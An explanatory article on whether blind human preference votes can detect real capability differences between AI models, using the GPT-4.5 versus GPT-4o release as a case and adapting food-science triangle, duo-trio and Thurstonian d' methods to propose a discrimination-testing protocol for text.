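# Can Human Preference Judgments Detect Real Capability Differences Between AI Models?

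## The question and the background it needs

In a human preference judgment, a person reads two AI-generated answers to the same prompt and picks the one they like better or find more useful. AI companies collect many of these judgments to compare their models with competitors' models and to train the next version. But the vote counts may not reflect capability, because people might fail to notice that one model is better, or might choose based on a difference unrelated to capability.

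### Versions, benchmarks and raters

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies release these models in versions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in that order. A new version may differ from the last in size, training data and tone at the same time. Users don't always welcome the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the complaints that followed when OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5 in August 2025.

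A model's capability is what it can get right or get done, measured by a check that does not depend on whether anyone likes the answer. The usual check is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known solutions. GPQA, for example, contains graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a search engine. SimpleQA has short factual questions that were chosen to be difficult and have one correct answer each.

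A rater is a person who compares or scores model outputs, and a preference judgment is a rater's choice of the output they like better or find more useful. The comparison is blind if the rater does not know which model produced which output. Blindness matters because a famous name, a high price or an excited launch announcement can influence how people judge an output. On public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. In July 2024 the journalist Benj Edwards, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reposted, called this a better way to judge new models than benchmarks, which miss the experience of using them.

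Preference judgments are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare outputs, and developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used this method on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so earlier raters' preferences had already shaped both models before any new rater compares them.

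### GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, on February 27, 2025. Stronger models have since replaced it, but its release is a useful case because several kinds of evidence about the same pair of models came out within days and conflicted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks" in a post reproduced in *On GPT-4.5* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Altman also said it was the first AI that "felt like talking to a thoughtful person" (Fortune, 2025). His remarks suggest that the gain would appear more in use than in test scores.

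The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) bear Altman out only if the rival is a model such as o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step before answering. Against GPT-4o, the nearest thing to a predecessor, GPT-4.5 did better on every benchmark in the announcement. Some of the figures, in percent:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
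| SimpleQA, correct answers | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15 |
| SimpleQA, invented answers | 37.1 | 61.8 | 80.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o also showed up in commercial work. Box, a company that stores documents for businesses, had both models extract roughly 17,000 items of information from about 510 legal contracts, with one attempt at each contract. GPT-4.5's accuracy was 19 percentage points higher, according to a post by Box's chief executive in VentureBeat's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an "odd" model, question its price*.

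OpenAI's human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 63.2 percent of professional queries and about 57 percent of queries in each of the other two categories, which Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released* lists as everyday queries and creative intelligence. OpenAI's text does not give the number of testers or mention whether they worked blind. Mowshowitz thought the margins were low and the effects subtle. Nathan Labenz, whom he quotes, thought 63 percent was respectable, since the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only about 70 to 30.

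How high should the win rate have been? Imagine a judge who cares only about correctness, never makes a mistake, and tosses a coin when both answers are right or both are wrong. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of questions that models A and B get right, *x* the share that only A gets right and *y* the share that only B gets right. A then wins *x* outright plus half of the remaining ties:

win rate of A = *x* + (1 − *x* − *y*)/2 = 1/2 + (*x* − *y*)/2 = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

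The last step holds because the questions that both models get right cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. The formula gives GPT-4.5 a win rate of about 62 percent with the SimpleQA scores and about 59 percent with the GPQA scores, close to what OpenAI's testers produced. This does not show that the testers were judging correctness, since most everyday queries are easier than GPQA and the testers may have been responding to tone. But a win rate of 57 or 63 percent does not by itself conflict with a benchmark gap of 18 or 24 points, because even a faultless judge would prefer the more accurate model by only a modest majority.

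### Karpathy's poll

A sharper conflict came from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had used GPT-4.5 for a few days before its release. In his launch post, which VentureBeat printed at length, he recalled a hackathon where people struggled to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. Everything was a little better "but in a diffuse way". He felt the same about GPT-4.5, which by his account used ten times as much computation in its initial training as GPT-4. He expected no advance in mathematics or code, so he chose five amusing prompts meant to bring out humour and creativity. He posted unlabelled answers from both models on X and let people vote for eight hours before revealing which model wrote which.

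GPT-4.5 lost four of the five. The news article *GPT-4.5* (2025) gives its share of each vote:

| Prompt | Share for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| A comic exchange of insults between the two models | 56% |
| A stand-up routine about OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and mythology | 35% |
| A poem by a nostalgic retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

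The average is 41 percent. This surprised Karpathy, who had found GPT-4.5's answers better in tone, cadence and creativity. He had called the older model GPT-4, but Willison (2025) identified it as GPT-4o in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*.

Some people blamed the voters. Among the reactions Mowshowitz collected, Peter Wildeford observed that ranking models by their writing requires an ability to recognise good writing, which many people lack, and Nabeel Qureshi found the difference between the two poems stark. Mowshowitz was half inclined to agree that people have no taste, but he had sided with the majority on all but one of the pairs himself, in several cases because he thought both answers were bad and one was slightly less so. He also saw that an appeal to taste can become circular if good taste is just whatever people with good taste prefer. Without an independent way to identify discerning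 voters, any model's poor result could be blamed on the voters' taste.

Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* that differences between the latest models had become so hard to feel that people excited about progress were as likely to be fooling themselves as to be perceiving a real improvement. Karpathy similarly worried that informal impressions in general left too much room for confirmation bias and rested on too few examples. He knew he was using GPT-4.5 when he formed his own impression of it, but his voters did not know which model had written each answer.

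Lambert also suggested why the two models might have been nearly equal at this kind of writing. He thought OpenAI had probably used the large model to help train the latest GPT-4o, then put the smaller model through more rounds of refinement because it was quicker to work with. He was guessing from outside the company. If he was right, the voters' choice was not surprising or a sign of poor taste, because OpenAI had put more work into the style of the model they chose.

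The comparison also used only five prompts, all of which called for whimsical writing, where neither model was at its best. If the two models were equally likely to win any given prompt, GPT-4.5 would win one or none of five about 19 percent of the time (6 of the 32 possible outcomes). More voters would not have helped, because they could only establish more firmly which of two particular poems was more popular. Each model wrote only one poem per prompt, and a second attempt might have come out quite differently. Two poems by GPT-4o alone could easily have split the vote 65 to 35.

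The small number of prompts is enough to explain the result, so the poll is weak evidence that people prefer GPT-4o's writing and even weaker evidence about anything else. The other explanations are still possible, but they can't all be right, because voters who lacked taste must have missed a real difference in quality, whereas if the enthusiasts were imagining things, there may have been no difference.

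### Three separate questions

Part of the confusion comes from asking people "which is better?" and treating their replies as answers to three different questions: whether they can tell the two models apart, whether they prefer one, and whether the preferred one is more capable.

People can tell models apart without preferring either. In 2025 an anonymous developer built a website for blind comparisons of GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The developer told VentureBeat that both models were instructed to write short answers without formatting because otherwise "its too easy to see which one is which". A user may recognise a model by its bullet points without caring whether an answer has them. Opposing preferences can also cancel out. If half the raters love lists and the other half hate them, each model gets 50 percent of the votes, even though every rater always sees the difference.

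A win rate of 57 percent is ambiguous in the same way. One model's answer could be clearly better in 14 percent of queries, with raters guessing in the rest (14 plus half of 86 is 57). Or 57 percent of raters could always prefer one model and 43 percent always the other. Raters can mostly not tell the models apart in the first case, but always can in the second. Mowshowitz wanted to see OpenAI's comparison repeated with an "about the same" button. That would help somewhat, although raters who press it may see no difference, or may see one and not mind.

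If blind raters do favour one model over many prompts by more than chance allows, they must be perceiving some difference between the two. Whether that difference is one of capability is the third question. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a user is upset about failing a test. GPT-4.5 replies with a few sympathetic lines and asks whether the user wants to talk or would like a distraction. The other reply is a numbered list of six recommendations. Many people would prefer the first, and they might be right to, but that preference doesn't show which model knows more chemistry. Developers can also optimize for preference directly. In April 2025 the operators of Chatbot Arena disclosed, in a statement that Willison reposted, that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was a "customized model to optimize for human preference".

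Which of two models is more capable depends on the task. GPT-4.5 answered four times as many SimpleQA questions correctly as o3-mini, but o3-mini solved more than twice as many AIME problems. A rater who preferred either model would be choosing the more capable one for some purposes and the less capable one for others.

Two models may differ in capability even when people notice no difference between them or have no preference. For example, two lists of dates and parties extracted from one of Box's contracts look equally tidy, and a reader finds the wrong entries only by going back to the contract.

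For GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, the third question has a fairly clear answer from the benchmarks above, and the second has a partial answer from OpenAI's testers. Hardly anyone has tried to answer the first. The closest study is a Turing test at the University of California San Diego, in which people chatted with a human and a machine and then decided which was which. Dataconomy reported that, without instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5 passed for human 36 percent of the time and GPT-4o 21 percent. This suggests the two models come across differently in conversation, but participants compared each model with a human and were not asked to tell the two models apart.

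### Why food science has methods for this

Food companies face the first question all the time. A manufacturer might switch to a cheaper sweetener, change its cocoa supplier or have to cut the salt in a soup. Chemical analysis can confirm that the recipe has changed, but the manufacturer needs to know whether the people who eat the product will notice.

Asking customers which version they prefer is a poor way to learn whether they notice a change, for the same reason that applies to lists and bullet points. An even split may mean that nobody noticed, and the company can save money by going ahead. It may also mean that everybody noticed and half of them now like the product less, and the company would lose customers by going ahead.

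Sensory scientists, who study how people perceive food and other products, use discrimination tests to measure whether people notice a difference, separately from which product they prefer. In the best-known version, the triangle test, a taster receives three samples, two of them from the same recipe, and picks the odd one out. The taster does not have to like any of them or explain what is different. Not requiring an explanation suits language models well, because many of GPT-4.5's admirers were sure it was better but could not say how.

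The comparison with food is limited because two answers from one language model can differ in wording, length and even conclusion. Two spoonfuls from one pot of soup taste almost identical, so a taster who picks out the odd sample has very probably detected a difference in recipe. A rater given three answers can always see that the texts differ, but has the harder task of recognising which two came from the same model.

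## Triangle and duo-trio tests of whether two models can be told apart

### The triangle test

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives a detailed procedure for the triangle test in *Sensory analysis* (2021). The organisers label the three samples with random three-digit codes. They use all six possible sets of products A and B (ABB, BAB, BBA, BAA, ABA and AAB) equally often, so each product is the odd one in half the sets, and the odd sample comes first, second and third equally often. Tasters may not talk to each other during the test. If the products differ in colour but the test is about taste, the organisers hide the colour with dim light or filters.

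Tasters must choose a sample even if they notice no difference, in which case they pick one at random and note on the form that they guessed. If they could answer "no difference", cautious people would do so more often than confident people, and the number of correct answers would depend on caution as well as the ability to taste a difference. When everyone must choose, people who can't tell the samples apart are right one time in three, however cautious they are.

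That known rate makes the statistics simple. If all *n* tasters are guessing, the probability that *k* or more of them are correct is

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × (1/3)^*i* × (2/3)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tasters out of *n*. This is the exact binomial test. FAO's *Practical example of the application of the simple triangular test*, from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, describes a manufacturer with 12 tasters and a new formulation. Eight tasters pick the odd sample. If everyone were guessing, exactly eight correct answers would have a probability of 1.5 percent, and eight or more would have a probability of 1.9 percent. This is below the 5 percent limit the manufacturer chose in advance, so the manufacturer concludes that the products taste different. Seven correct answers would not have been enough,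 because guessing produces seven or more 6.6 percent of the time.

The same count gives an estimate of how many people noticed. Suppose a share *d* of tasters can identify the odd sample and the rest guess. The proportion of correct answers is then *p* = *d* + (1 − *d*)/3, and solving for *d* gives

*d* = (*p* − 1/3) / (2/3)

With eight of 12 correct, *d* is 0.5, which corresponds to six tasters noticing the difference and two of the other six guessing right. With so few tasters the estimate is very rough. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.85, and ISO gives 24 to 30 tasters as typical. The formula assumes that a taster either always notices the difference or never does. The next section explains d-prime, an alternative measure that drops this assumption.

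*Large sensory analysis of vegetables from conventional, organic and no-till practices* (Loustau, Lefer and Ducos, 2022) reports 15 triangle tests on 942 untrained consumers in south-west France. In one test, 43 people tasted organic and conventional zucchini, and 23 picked the odd sample. Guessing would produce a result that good only 0.5 percent of the time, and the formula puts the share of discriminators at 30 percent, or 13 people. Loustau and colleagues also asked which sample people preferred. After subtracting the lucky guesses, they estimated that the 13 discriminators were split almost evenly, with six preferring the organic zucchini and seven the conventional. Ten of the 15 tests showed a significant difference, but only four showed a significant preference. Part of that gap comes from sample size, since the preference figures included only people who had picked the odd sample.

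### The duo-trio test

In a duo-trio test, one of the three samples is labeled "reference". The taster tries it first, then tries two coded samples and says which one matches it. A guess is right half the time. ISO's *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Duo-trio test* describes two versions. If tasters already know one product well, that product is always the reference, and only the order of the coded samples varies. If they know neither product better, each is the reference in half the sets, which makes four possible orders.

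The duo-trio task is easier than finding the odd one out, but each answer carries less information because guessing succeeds more often. If eight of 12 tasters are correct, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is 19 percent, ten times higher than in the triangle test. The share of discriminators is (*p* − 1/2)/(1/2), here a third. A company therefore needs more people than for a triangle test. In an example from the final draft of ISO's 2026 edition, 53 tasters give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that 30 percent of people notice, at a significance level of 10 percent. A stricter test, for a difference that 25 percent notice and at a significance level of 5 percent, needs 102 tasters.

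ISO also advises against asking tasters which sample they prefer after they have picked the odd one out, because that choice may bias their answer. A person who has just called one sample odd may start to find fault with it. The vegetable tasters answered both questions on the same sheet, which is another reason to treat their preferences with caution.

With language models, a fixed reference would suit people who have used one model for months and are about to receive its replacement, because they already know how the old one writes. Alternating references would suit people who are new to both models.

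### What a chance result leaves open

In another test by Loustau and colleagues, 22 of 54 people picked the odd sample when comparing no-till and organic fava beans. Guessing would give 18 correct answers on average, and 22 or more about 16 percent of the time, so the result is not significant. It also doesn't show that the two taste the same. If 29 percent of people could taste the difference, a test of this size would still produce 22 or fewer correct answers about one time in twenty.

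Smaller tests miss real differences more often. With six tasters, significance at the 5 percent level takes five correct answers. Even if half of all people could tell the products apart, six tasters would give fewer than five correct answers about 65 percent of the time. A company that wanted to claim nobody noticed its new recipe or model could usually get that result by testing very few people.

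An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the company. No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, so the company first states the largest difference it is willing to ignore. It then assumes that the real difference is at least that large and checks whether the data make this assumption implausible. ISO calls this testing for similarity and notes that similar products are close enough to be interchangeable, though not necessarily identical.

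Suppose 240 people each judge one triangle, and the company decides that a difference matters only if at least 20 percent of people notice it. If exactly 20 percent notice, the expected number of correct answers is 112, or 46.7 percent. A count of 98 or fewer would then occur only 4 percent of the time, so it supports the claim that fewer than 20 percent notice. A count of 93 or more is enough to reject guessing. A count of 95 meets both conditions, which supports the conclusion that some people can tell the products apart, but too few to matter by the company's standard.

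ISO's guidance on how many people a similarity test needs has been inconsistent. Its 2021 triangle standard recommends about 60, twice as many as for a difference test. A 2025 draft of the duo-trio standard had a similar rule, but the final draft replaced it with worked examples in which similarity and difference tests need almost the same number of people when the limit and the error rates are the same. In one example, 53 tasters are needed to detect a difference and 49 to show similarity.

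Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, used an equivalence test on text from a language model. TextSeal is a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a program recognise the text as machine-generated but that readers should not notice. One model answered 6,000 questions in five languages, once with the watermark and once without. Three annotators compared each pair blind, choosing one answer, "both equally good" or "both equally bad". By majority vote, the watermarked answer won 643 times, the unwatermarked answer won 620 times, and the remaining 79 percent of pairs were ties.

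A binomial test excluding ties gave a p-value of 0.54, so there was no sign of a preference. To support the stronger claim that any preference was small, Sander and colleagues set a limit of 5 percentage points on the difference between the two win rates, with ties included in the total. They then ran two one-sided tests, one against a watermark advantage of 5 points or more and one against a disadvantage of 5 points or more. Passing both at the 5 percent level is equivalent to the 90 percent confidence interval lying entirely within those limits. The observed difference was 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.6 to +1.4, so the watermark passed both tests easily.

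It also passed in English, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, but failed in Arabic, where the interval reached 5.2 points, just past the limit. Arabic had fewer ties than the other languages, and the watermarked answer won 201 times and lost 181. The ordinary test for Arabic had found no significant difference (p = 0.33), so treating a non-significant result as proof of sameness would have counted Arabic as a pass.

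The 5-point limit is looser than it looks. Only 21 percent of pairs had a winner, so one version could win 62 percent of those before reaching the limit. This hardly matters for the overall result, because the actual figure was 51 percent, but it would matter in a closer case.

A bigger problem is that the annotators were giving preferences. Sander and colleagues treat ties as direct evidence that the annotators could not distinguish the two answers. But in 1,157 of the ties the majority had called both answers bad, and in another 706 the three annotators had each chosen a different option. A person can easily tell two bad answers apart. The study is good evidence that people like watermarked text about as much as ordinary text, but weaker evidence that they can't tell which is which. The watermark's design makes it likely that they can't, since each word keeps the same probability of being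 chosen. The researchers had to check capability separately, using a different model. In one of the two settings they tried, its average accuracy over 12 benchmarks was 70.6 percent both with and without the watermark.

### Four speech-enhancement systems

The clearest example of running both discrimination and preference tests on AI systems comes from speech enhancement, which removes noise from recordings of people talking. Developers usually compare these systems by quality scores, and the best systems now score so similarly that it is unclear whether listeners would notice the difference. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (Jepsen and Jensen, 2026) tested four of them: MP-SENet, MambAttention, MeanFlowSE and StoRM.

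They ran 45 noisy recordings, each cut to four seconds, through the systems and equalised the loudness. They paired the systems with each other and with the clean original speech, and used three of the ten resulting pairings for each recording. They assigned each of the 92 online volunteers, all of whom had passed a headphone check, 30 triangle trials and 30 preference trials, in separate blocks. In a triangle trial, volunteers heard the same sentence three times, with two of the versions identical, and picked the odd one out. In a preference trial, they heard two versions and said which they would prefer for everyday listening, or chose "no preference".

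Listeners picked the odd version in 1,775 of 2,541 trials, or 70 percent, and did better than chance on every pairing. They were best at telling StoRM from clean speech (83 percent) and worst at telling MambAttention from MeanFlowSE (56 percent). Success varied even more by recording than by pairing, from an average of 34 percent on one recording, which is no better than guessing, to 100 percent on another. Some of this spread is noise, because each combination of recording and pairing received only about 19 answers.

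Listeners expressed a preference in 68 percent of preference trials. Jepsen and Jensen note that this is slightly below the 70 percent in the triangle test, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 70 percent includes lucky guesses. With the correction for guessing, listeners noticed the difference in about 55 percent of trials, so they seem to have expressed preferences more often than they noticed differences. The triangle test may be harder because listeners must hold three sounds in memory instead of two. But some listeners may also have named a favourite when they had heard no difference, even though they were free to say so.

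Listeners could sometimes hear a difference without agreeing on which they preferred. They could tell MambAttention's output from clean speech, yet on average they liked the two equally. They preferred both to the other three systems. They could also tell those three apart, but had no clear favourite among them. A developer who had run only the preference test might have concluded that the three sounded the same.

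The researchers also checked whether the usual quality scores predict what people hear. PESQ, one of the most popular, compares a processed recording with the clean original. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a larger difference in score always went with a stronger response from listeners and 0 means no relationship.

| Score | Telling the versions apart | Expressing any preference | Which version listeners preferred |
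|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| ESTOI | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SCOREQ | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| SQUIM's estimate of STOI | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The scores in the bottom two rows have an unfair advantage because their correlations include comparisons with clean speech, which include some of the easiest differences to hear. Jepsen and Jensen left these comparisons out for PESQ and ESTOI, which need the clean recording as a reference. ESTOI still did much better than PESQ, so the restriction alone does not explain PESQ's poor result. At least among these systems, a gap in PESQ is almost no help in predicting whether people will hear a difference.

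### Moving the test to text

In the audio study, the two matching samples were the same file played twice. Repeating an answer word for word would make a text test worthless, because a rater could find the odd one out by comparing the opening words and would score 100 percent even if one model had written all three. The two matching samples therefore have to be separate answers that the same model wrote to the same prompt.

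Variation within each model's responses then becomes noise, and the amount depends on the prompt. When asked for the capital of Australia, both models may write the same sentence every time, so the rater can't tell them apart. Poems from the same model may vary so much that its usual patterns are hard to spot. Both ISO standards restrict these tests to products that are homogeneous or fairly homogeneous, which most text is not.

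A triangle test can produce false positives if every rater sees the same three answers. Suppose a company generates two answers from model A and one from an identical model B, then shows them to 100 raters. One answer happens to be twice as long as the others, so nearly everyone picks it as the odd one out. There is a one-in-three chance that this answer came from model B. If it did, nearly all the raters are correct, and the binomial test gives very strong evidence of a difference that doesn't exist. Adding raters doesn't help, because they would all judge the same three answers.

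Generating new answers for every trial solves this problem. If the two models behave identically, the three new answers are interchangeable, so the chance of picking the odd one is exactly one in three, however much the answers vary. Variation then makes the test less sensitive but not misleading.

A subtler problem arises when one model's answers vary more than the other's. Suppose model A writes either very short or very long answers and model B always writes medium ones. In a set with one answer from A and two from B, A's answer stands out. But in a set with a short and a long answer from A, B's medium answer stands out least, so raters will tend to pick one of A's. Their success rate on such sets can fall below a third even though the difference between the models is easy to describe. Results for the two kinds of set are therefore worth reporting separately as well as together.

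For products that vary from batch to batch, food scientists can use degree-of-difference testing, which Aust and three colleagues introduced in 1985. Raters receive two samples and rate how different they are. Some pairs contain the old and new recipes, and others contain two samples of the old recipe, for instance from different batches. The change counts as noticeable only if raters find the old-new pairs more different than the old-old pairs.

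This method adapts easily to text. Raters would see two answers to the same prompt, sometimes from different models and sometimes from the same one. If pairs from different models scored 4.3 out of 10 for difference on average and pairs from the same model scored 4.0, changing the model would add only 0.3 to the variation that users already see. Raters also read two answers per trial instead of three. But people use rating scales differently, so the comparison has to be made within each rater, and there is no guessing rate to use as a baseline. Neither method identifies what raters noticed. The triangle test gives a simpler answer to whether they can tell the models apart at all, while degree-of-difference ratings are better for judging whether a model change is large compared with ordinary variation.

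A search of the preprint server arXiv found no triangle test on language models. The search did not cover duo-trio tests or ABX tests, in which a person decides which of two labelled samples matches a third. Companies may have run such tests without publishing the results.

The closest published studies are Turing tests, like the San Diego one with GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges tried to tell a human from a language model in 36 games played in Finnish. Their final verdict was right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided, so the model met the study's criterion for passing. With only 33 decided verdicts, the judges' true success rate could be from about a third to more than two thirds.

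### A protocol for text

A team could run a triangle test on two language models as follows.

1. Decide in advance whose perception matters, for which uses, and how often people would have to notice the difference for it to matter. "Regular users, everyday queries, 20 percent of trials" would do.
2. Draw a few hundred prompts at random from real use. People who know the models should not pick the prompts, because they will pick ones where they expect a difference. The audio results varied so much between recordings that five or ten prompts could easily give the wrong impression.
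3. Generate three new answers for each trial, with the settings that users would get. Keep the refusals and the bad answers.
4. Run one version of the test with the original formatting and another with the formatting removed. If success falls to chance in the second version, raters were recognising the layout.
5. Use all six orders equally often, require a choice, and don't let a rater see the same prompt twice. Don't tell raters whether they were right until the end, or they may learn one model's favourite phrases during the test.
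6. Mix in control trials in which a single model wrote all three answers.
7. Ask about preference in a separate block with different prompts, or ask different people.

It is hard to remove all the formatting from a model's answers without risking a change to their content. Sander and colleagues instructed their model to write 50 to 150 words of plain prose, without bullet points or headers. The length limit makes three answers much easier to compare, but the instruction can change what a model says as well as how the answer looks. Deleting bullet symbols and bold type afterwards keeps the wording the same, but a list is still recognisable without its bullets. Formatting is also part of what users get, so answers with their original layout are the better guide to whether users will notice a change.

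The control trials check the procedure. Model A writes all three answers, but the team sends two through model A's system and one through model B's. Raters should pick out the "odd" answer a third of the time. If they do so much more often, something other than the model distinguishes it, such as a different font or an answer that the software cut short. Controls are just as useful in the preference block. If raters express a preference in 60 percent of pairs from one model, a figure of 65 percent for pairs from two models is much weaker evidence of a difference than it would seem without the control.

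Most teams will want several trials from each rater, since recruiting people is expensive. ISO prefers one trial per person but accepts repeated trials when testing for a difference, because if nobody can tell the products apart, every answer is an independent guess no matter who gives it. When testing for similarity, it is not valid to treat repeated trials as if they came from different people, because some people may be much better at noticing the difference than others. In that case, 12 answers from one person give less information about the population than one answer from each of 12 people.

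*Thurstonian Models for Sensory Discrimination* (Christensen and Brockhoff, 2023), the manual for a free statistics package, describes a model in which each rater has a personal probability *d* of noticing the difference on a given trial. In a triangle test, the rater's chance of a correct answer is then 1/3 + (2/3)*d*. The values of *d* follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The software estimates the mean of this distribution and a second number, also between 0 and 1, that measures how much raters differ.

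The second number can change the meaning of a result. Suppose raters judge 12 triangles each and get half of them right overall, which corresponds to noticing the difference in 25 percent of trials. Every rater might notice it a quarter of the time and score about six, in which case the model change would be faintly noticeable to everyone. Or a quarter of the raters might always notice it and score 12, while the rest guess and score about four. Most users would then never detect the change, but a minority would see it every time and might complain loudly.

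## How large a difference must be before people notice it

The same soup tastes saltier on one spoonful than on the next, so a person can sincerely judge the less salty of two soups to be the saltier one, without guessing. The share of discriminators leaves out this variation because it assumes that a person either perceives a difference or doesn't. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone included the variation in a model of how people compare things. The model measures how far apart two things seem, even if they have no physical scale. It also explains how people can fail a triangle test and still show a consistent preference between the same two products.

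### The Thurstone model

Suppose soup B has a little more salt than soup A. Each spoonful gives the taster an impression of saltiness. Impressions of A scatter around a mean μ_A in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and impressions of B scatter around a higher mean μ_B with the same σ. D-prime is the distance between the means, in units of that scatter:

d' = (μ_B − μ_A) / σ

If d' is 0, the two curves coincide and nobody can tell the soups apart. At 1, the curves overlap heavily. At 4 or more, people can easily tell the soups apart, according to *Worksheets for Sensory Difference Testing* (Hosom, 2021).

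In a two-way choice (short for two-alternative forced choice), the taster tries one spoonful of each and says which is saltier. The taster is right whenever B's impression happens to be stronger than A's. The gap between the two impressions has mean μ_B − μ_A. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, so its standard deviation is √(σ² + σ²), or √2 × σ. The chance of a correct answer is therefore

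P = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the general version, in which each item has its own standard deviation. That version suits language models better. If "saltier" becomes "better", the scatter comes partly from the rater's changing judgment and partly from the answers themselves, and one model may be more erratic than the other. A large gap in average quality can then produce a small d', because both models' answers vary so much.

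Other tests have other decision rules. In a duo-trio test, the taster picks the coded sample whose impression is closer to that of the reference, which gives

P = 1 − Φ(d'/√2) − Φ(d'/√6) + 2Φ(d'/√2)Φ(d'/√6)

In a triangle test, the taster finds the two impressions that are closest together and calls the third one odd. A psychometric function is a curve that gives the chance of a correct answer for every size of difference. For the triangle test, its formula is an integral that a computer has to evaluate. *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) lists the formulas for this and other discrimination tests.

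The curves differ greatly. The table uses success rates from *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2024) for a d' of about 1. In the directed three-way test, the taster gets two spoonfuls of A and one of B and must say which is saltiest. The last column applies the usual correction for guessing.

| Test | Guessing rate | Success at d' ≈ 1 | Apparent share of discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|
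| Two-way choice | 50% | 76% | 52% |
| Directed three-way | 33% | 64% | 46% |
| Duo-trio | 50% | 58% | 16% |
| Triangle | 33% | 42% | 13% |

For the same people and the same two soups, the estimated share who can tell the soups apart is 52 percent or 13 percent, depending on the question asked. A limit such as "fewer than 20 percent notice" is therefore much looser than it sounds if it comes from a triangle test. Christensen converts 20 percent in a triangle test to a d' of 1.29, a difference that people would identify correctly 82 percent of the time in a two-way choice.

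### The paradox of discriminatory non-discriminators

Food scientists observed this before they could explain it. Byer and Abrams reported in the 1950s that tasters who failed to find the odd sample could still do well when asked which sample was stronger. Gridgeman returned to the problem in 1970, and it became known as the paradox of discriminatory non-discriminators.

The same impressions can lead to a right answer on one question and a wrong answer on the other because the two questions use different decision rules. Suppose the two spoonfuls of A give saltiness impressions of 2 and 5, and the spoonful of B gives 6. Asked which is saltiest, the taster picks the 6 and is right. Asked which is odd, the taster sees that 5 and 6 are close together, picks the 2, and is wrong. The directed question only requires B to seem saltiest, but the triangle question requires the two spoonfuls of A to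 seem more like each other than either seems like B.

*Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics* (Frijters, 1980) tested this explanation with smells. If it is right, the triangle and the directed question should give different success rates but the same d'. Eighteen employees of a Dutch poultry research institute sniffed sets of three paper strips dipped in a fragrance chemical. Each set combined a standard concentration with one of six weaker or stronger ones. On separate occasions, they had to pick the odd strip, the strongest or the weakest.

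With the most dilute solution, about a third of the standard concentration, two groups of nine found the odd strip in 54 and 57 percent of trials. When asked for the strongest strip, they were right 80 percent of the time. These three rates convert to similar d' values of 1.66, 1.84 and 1.63, even though the percentages differ widely. When asked for the weakest strip, they were right 91 percent of the time, which gives a higher d' of 2.28, but each of these figures rests on only 54 trials.

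Frijters therefore plotted d' against the logarithm of the concentration ratio and compared whole lines. The average slope was 3.90 for the odd-strip instruction and 3.56 for the directed ones. The difference was not significant, but that does not prove the slopes equal. The reported test statistic implies a 95 percent interval for the difference of about −0.3 to 1.0, so the methods agree to within roughly a quarter, which is still impressive given how different the raw percentages were.

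Frijters also thought the usual triangle instruction was misleading, because two identical samples almost never give identical impressions and people often report that all three seem different. He suggested asking which two samples are most similar. That wording would suit text even better, since three answers from language models nearly always differ.

### What a 57 percent win rate implies

GPT-4.5 had a 57 percent win rate over GPT-4o in everyday queries. If we treat this as a two-way choice, Φ(d'/√2) = 0.57. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, reaches 0.57 at 0.176, so d' is 0.176 × √2, or about 0.25.

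How many trials would a team need to detect a distance that small? Let *p*₀ be the guessing rate and *p* the expected success rate. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the standard approximation is

*n* = [ (0.84 √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))) / (*p* − *p*₀) ]²

The table applies it to three two-way success rates. The middle one is GPT-4.5's win rate in professional queries.

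| Two-way success | d' | Triangle success | Duo-trio success | Two-way trials | Triangle trials | Duo-trio trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.25 | 33.9% | 50.6% | 314 | 42,600 | 47,900 |
| 63.2% | 0.48 | 35.4% | 52.0% | 87 | 3,300 | 3,700 |
| 76% | 1.00 | 41.8% | 58.2% | 21 | 200 | 230 |

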